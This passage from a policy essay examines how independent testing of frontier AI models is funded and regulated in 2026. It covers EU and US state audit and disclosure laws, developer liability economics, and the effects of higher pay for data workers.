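A fee of 0.1% of revenue would have raised about $16 million from Anthropic alone in the first half of 2026. By comparison, METR received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Illinois has created a small precedent. Its new AI law lets a state agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but these fees don't pay for testing models.

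Public funding would make testing less dependent on donors, though governments can also lose interest or apply pressure. Funding alone wouldn't oblige developers to let testers examine their systems, so it has to come with a right of access and some right to publish.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. The safety chapter of its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must also give these evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

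A company is exempt from using an evaluator if it has already shown that the model is as safe as another that complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exemption relies partly on benchmark scores, which may miss a fault that appears only in unusual conversations. The second could reward companies for offering low fees. If a company offers half the going rate and nobody applies, someone has to decide whether it made a reasonable effort.

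American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and gives government a role in checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach a critical first step. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three require large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but only Illinois requires an outside audit.

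| Rule | Start | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign | Must assess models for systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developer describes how it uses them |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developer describes how it uses them |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Must audit compliance every year |
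| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registry due by January 2029 | AI auditors must register |

The Illinois audit covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, but does not have to test a model. A developer that makes little use of outside testers, and honestly says so, could apparently pass.

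The Act deals with some of the bad incentives in testing. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, which rules out equity, and the fee can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The developer also publishes the report with redactions. It must explain the redactions where possible, but even the state's regulators are entitled only to a redacted copy. A request like Liam Byrne's for METR's full assessment of Anthropic might therefore fail in Illinois too.

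California's two newer laws, signed in September 2026, create standards and a registry for AI auditors, and from 2029 they bar unregistered people from carrying out audits that the laws cover (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). They don't require developers to hire an auditor. Virginia has asked a commission to study licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, hopes that AI auditors will protect their reputations as accountants do, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the example also shows that the risk to an auditor's reputation doesn't always prevent bad audits, since Arthur Andersen approved the accounts anyway.

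Federal policy could change these arrangements. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that a developer can satisfy the Illinois law by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognises one. The firm also thinks the Illinois law is more likely than the other states' laws to face a federal challenge, because it requires audits.

### Making developers pay for harm

A better division of revenue can't fund a check that protects only strangers. Liability can, by making the developer pay for some of the harm. If it pays a fraction *λ*, the industry keeps adding checks until

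*R*′(*x*) + *λH*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*)

where *R* is revenue, *H* the harm prevented and *C* the cost, as before. Consider again the check that costs $30, adds $20 to revenue and prevents an average of $200 in harm. A developer that did its own checking would find this worthwhile if it paid for just 5% of the harm. If a vendor did the checking and got half of what the developer gained, the developer would have to be liable for 20%. Even quite weak liability could therefore make a difference, and a stronger bargaining position for the vendor would help it work. (Tsoy's finding that liability has no effect applies when a regulator only moves existing liability from one company to another.)

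Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the earlier example, fixing a flaw would take two weeks and cost $140 million in lost sales. Releasing without the fix carried a 1% chance of a $5 billion scandal and a 1% chance of $20 billion in harm to others. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect release to cost $250 million, so it would wait. If it could pay only $5 billion in damages before going bankrupt, it would expect release to cost $100 million and go ahead. Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer with its own money at stake could demand tests before release.

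Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing, since a developer may not want to commission a report that a court could later use against it. A law could address this by protecting developers that pass an independent review, and an earlier version of SB 813 might have done so, judging by LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Developers would then have paid for reviews, but they would have had less reason to look for further faults after passing.

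The new state laws add little liability. The Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits under them, so victims would have to rely on other law. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A developer that would lose $140 million in sales by waiting two weeks wouldn't wait to avoid such a fine, although it might to avoid the publicity.

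Minimum safety levels don't depend on what a company can pay after a disaster. Based on their model, Laufer and colleagues suggest setting them for both developers and application companies, and Laufer repeats this advice in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. But a regulator needs something it can measure, and a measurable requirement doesn't guarantee careful work. If it required a second opinion on every refusal label, for example, both opinions could still be careless.

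### Prices, delays and lost jobs

Higher pay for data workers would probably not raise AI prices much. If their pay came to 2.3% of a developer's revenue, as in the earlier comparison of Mercor's figures with Anthropic's, doubling it and passing the full increase on to customers would raise prices by 2.3%. Small developers might find the pay increase harder to absorb than Anthropic would.

Delay is a bigger burden of testing than fees. A two-week delay can be expensive, and it keeps a useful model from customers. A developer that delays a release for testing may lose business to a rival that doesn't, which is a good reason for rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI supported California's audit laws and called for mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the laws because it feared that standards would differ from state to state. AEI's *Regulating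 the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

Latham & Watkins expects few people to have both auditing experience and knowledge of AI safety. The Illinois law could therefore reduce the kind of model testing that found new weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI, if its audits of paperwork draw the best testers away.

Paying people more for data could also speed up automation. When human labels cost more, an AI labeller becomes more attractive. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious reason. In its model, a platform sells human creators' pictures alongside images from an AI trained on those pictures. If creators earn nothing from the AI, any who sell no pictures will leave and take their data with them, so the platform keeps the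 price of human work low enough for it to sell. If creators get part of the AI's revenue, they stay even without sales. The platform then raises the price of their pictures, and more customers switch to AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before. Creators end up richer and customers worse off, but the total gain is larger.

This result doesn't apply directly to most data workers, because they couldn't withdraw labels they have already sold. It is more relevant to experts who regularly supply new material and sell services that compete with the model, as some lawyers do.

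The most serious objection to a worldwide minimum of $15 an hour is that it could end many data jobs in poorer countries. At a garment factory in Karur, India, 60 of the 200 workers wear cameras on the job to produce training data. One of them earns about ₹10,000 a month on top of his wages by recording himself ironing. Policy Circle puts the rate for this recording at ₹250 to ₹450 an hour, roughly $3 to $5, and notes that data work gives an income to young women with few other chances of formal employment. Minimum rates set country by country would be safer, as would paid training and honest task times, which don't require the same wage everywhere.
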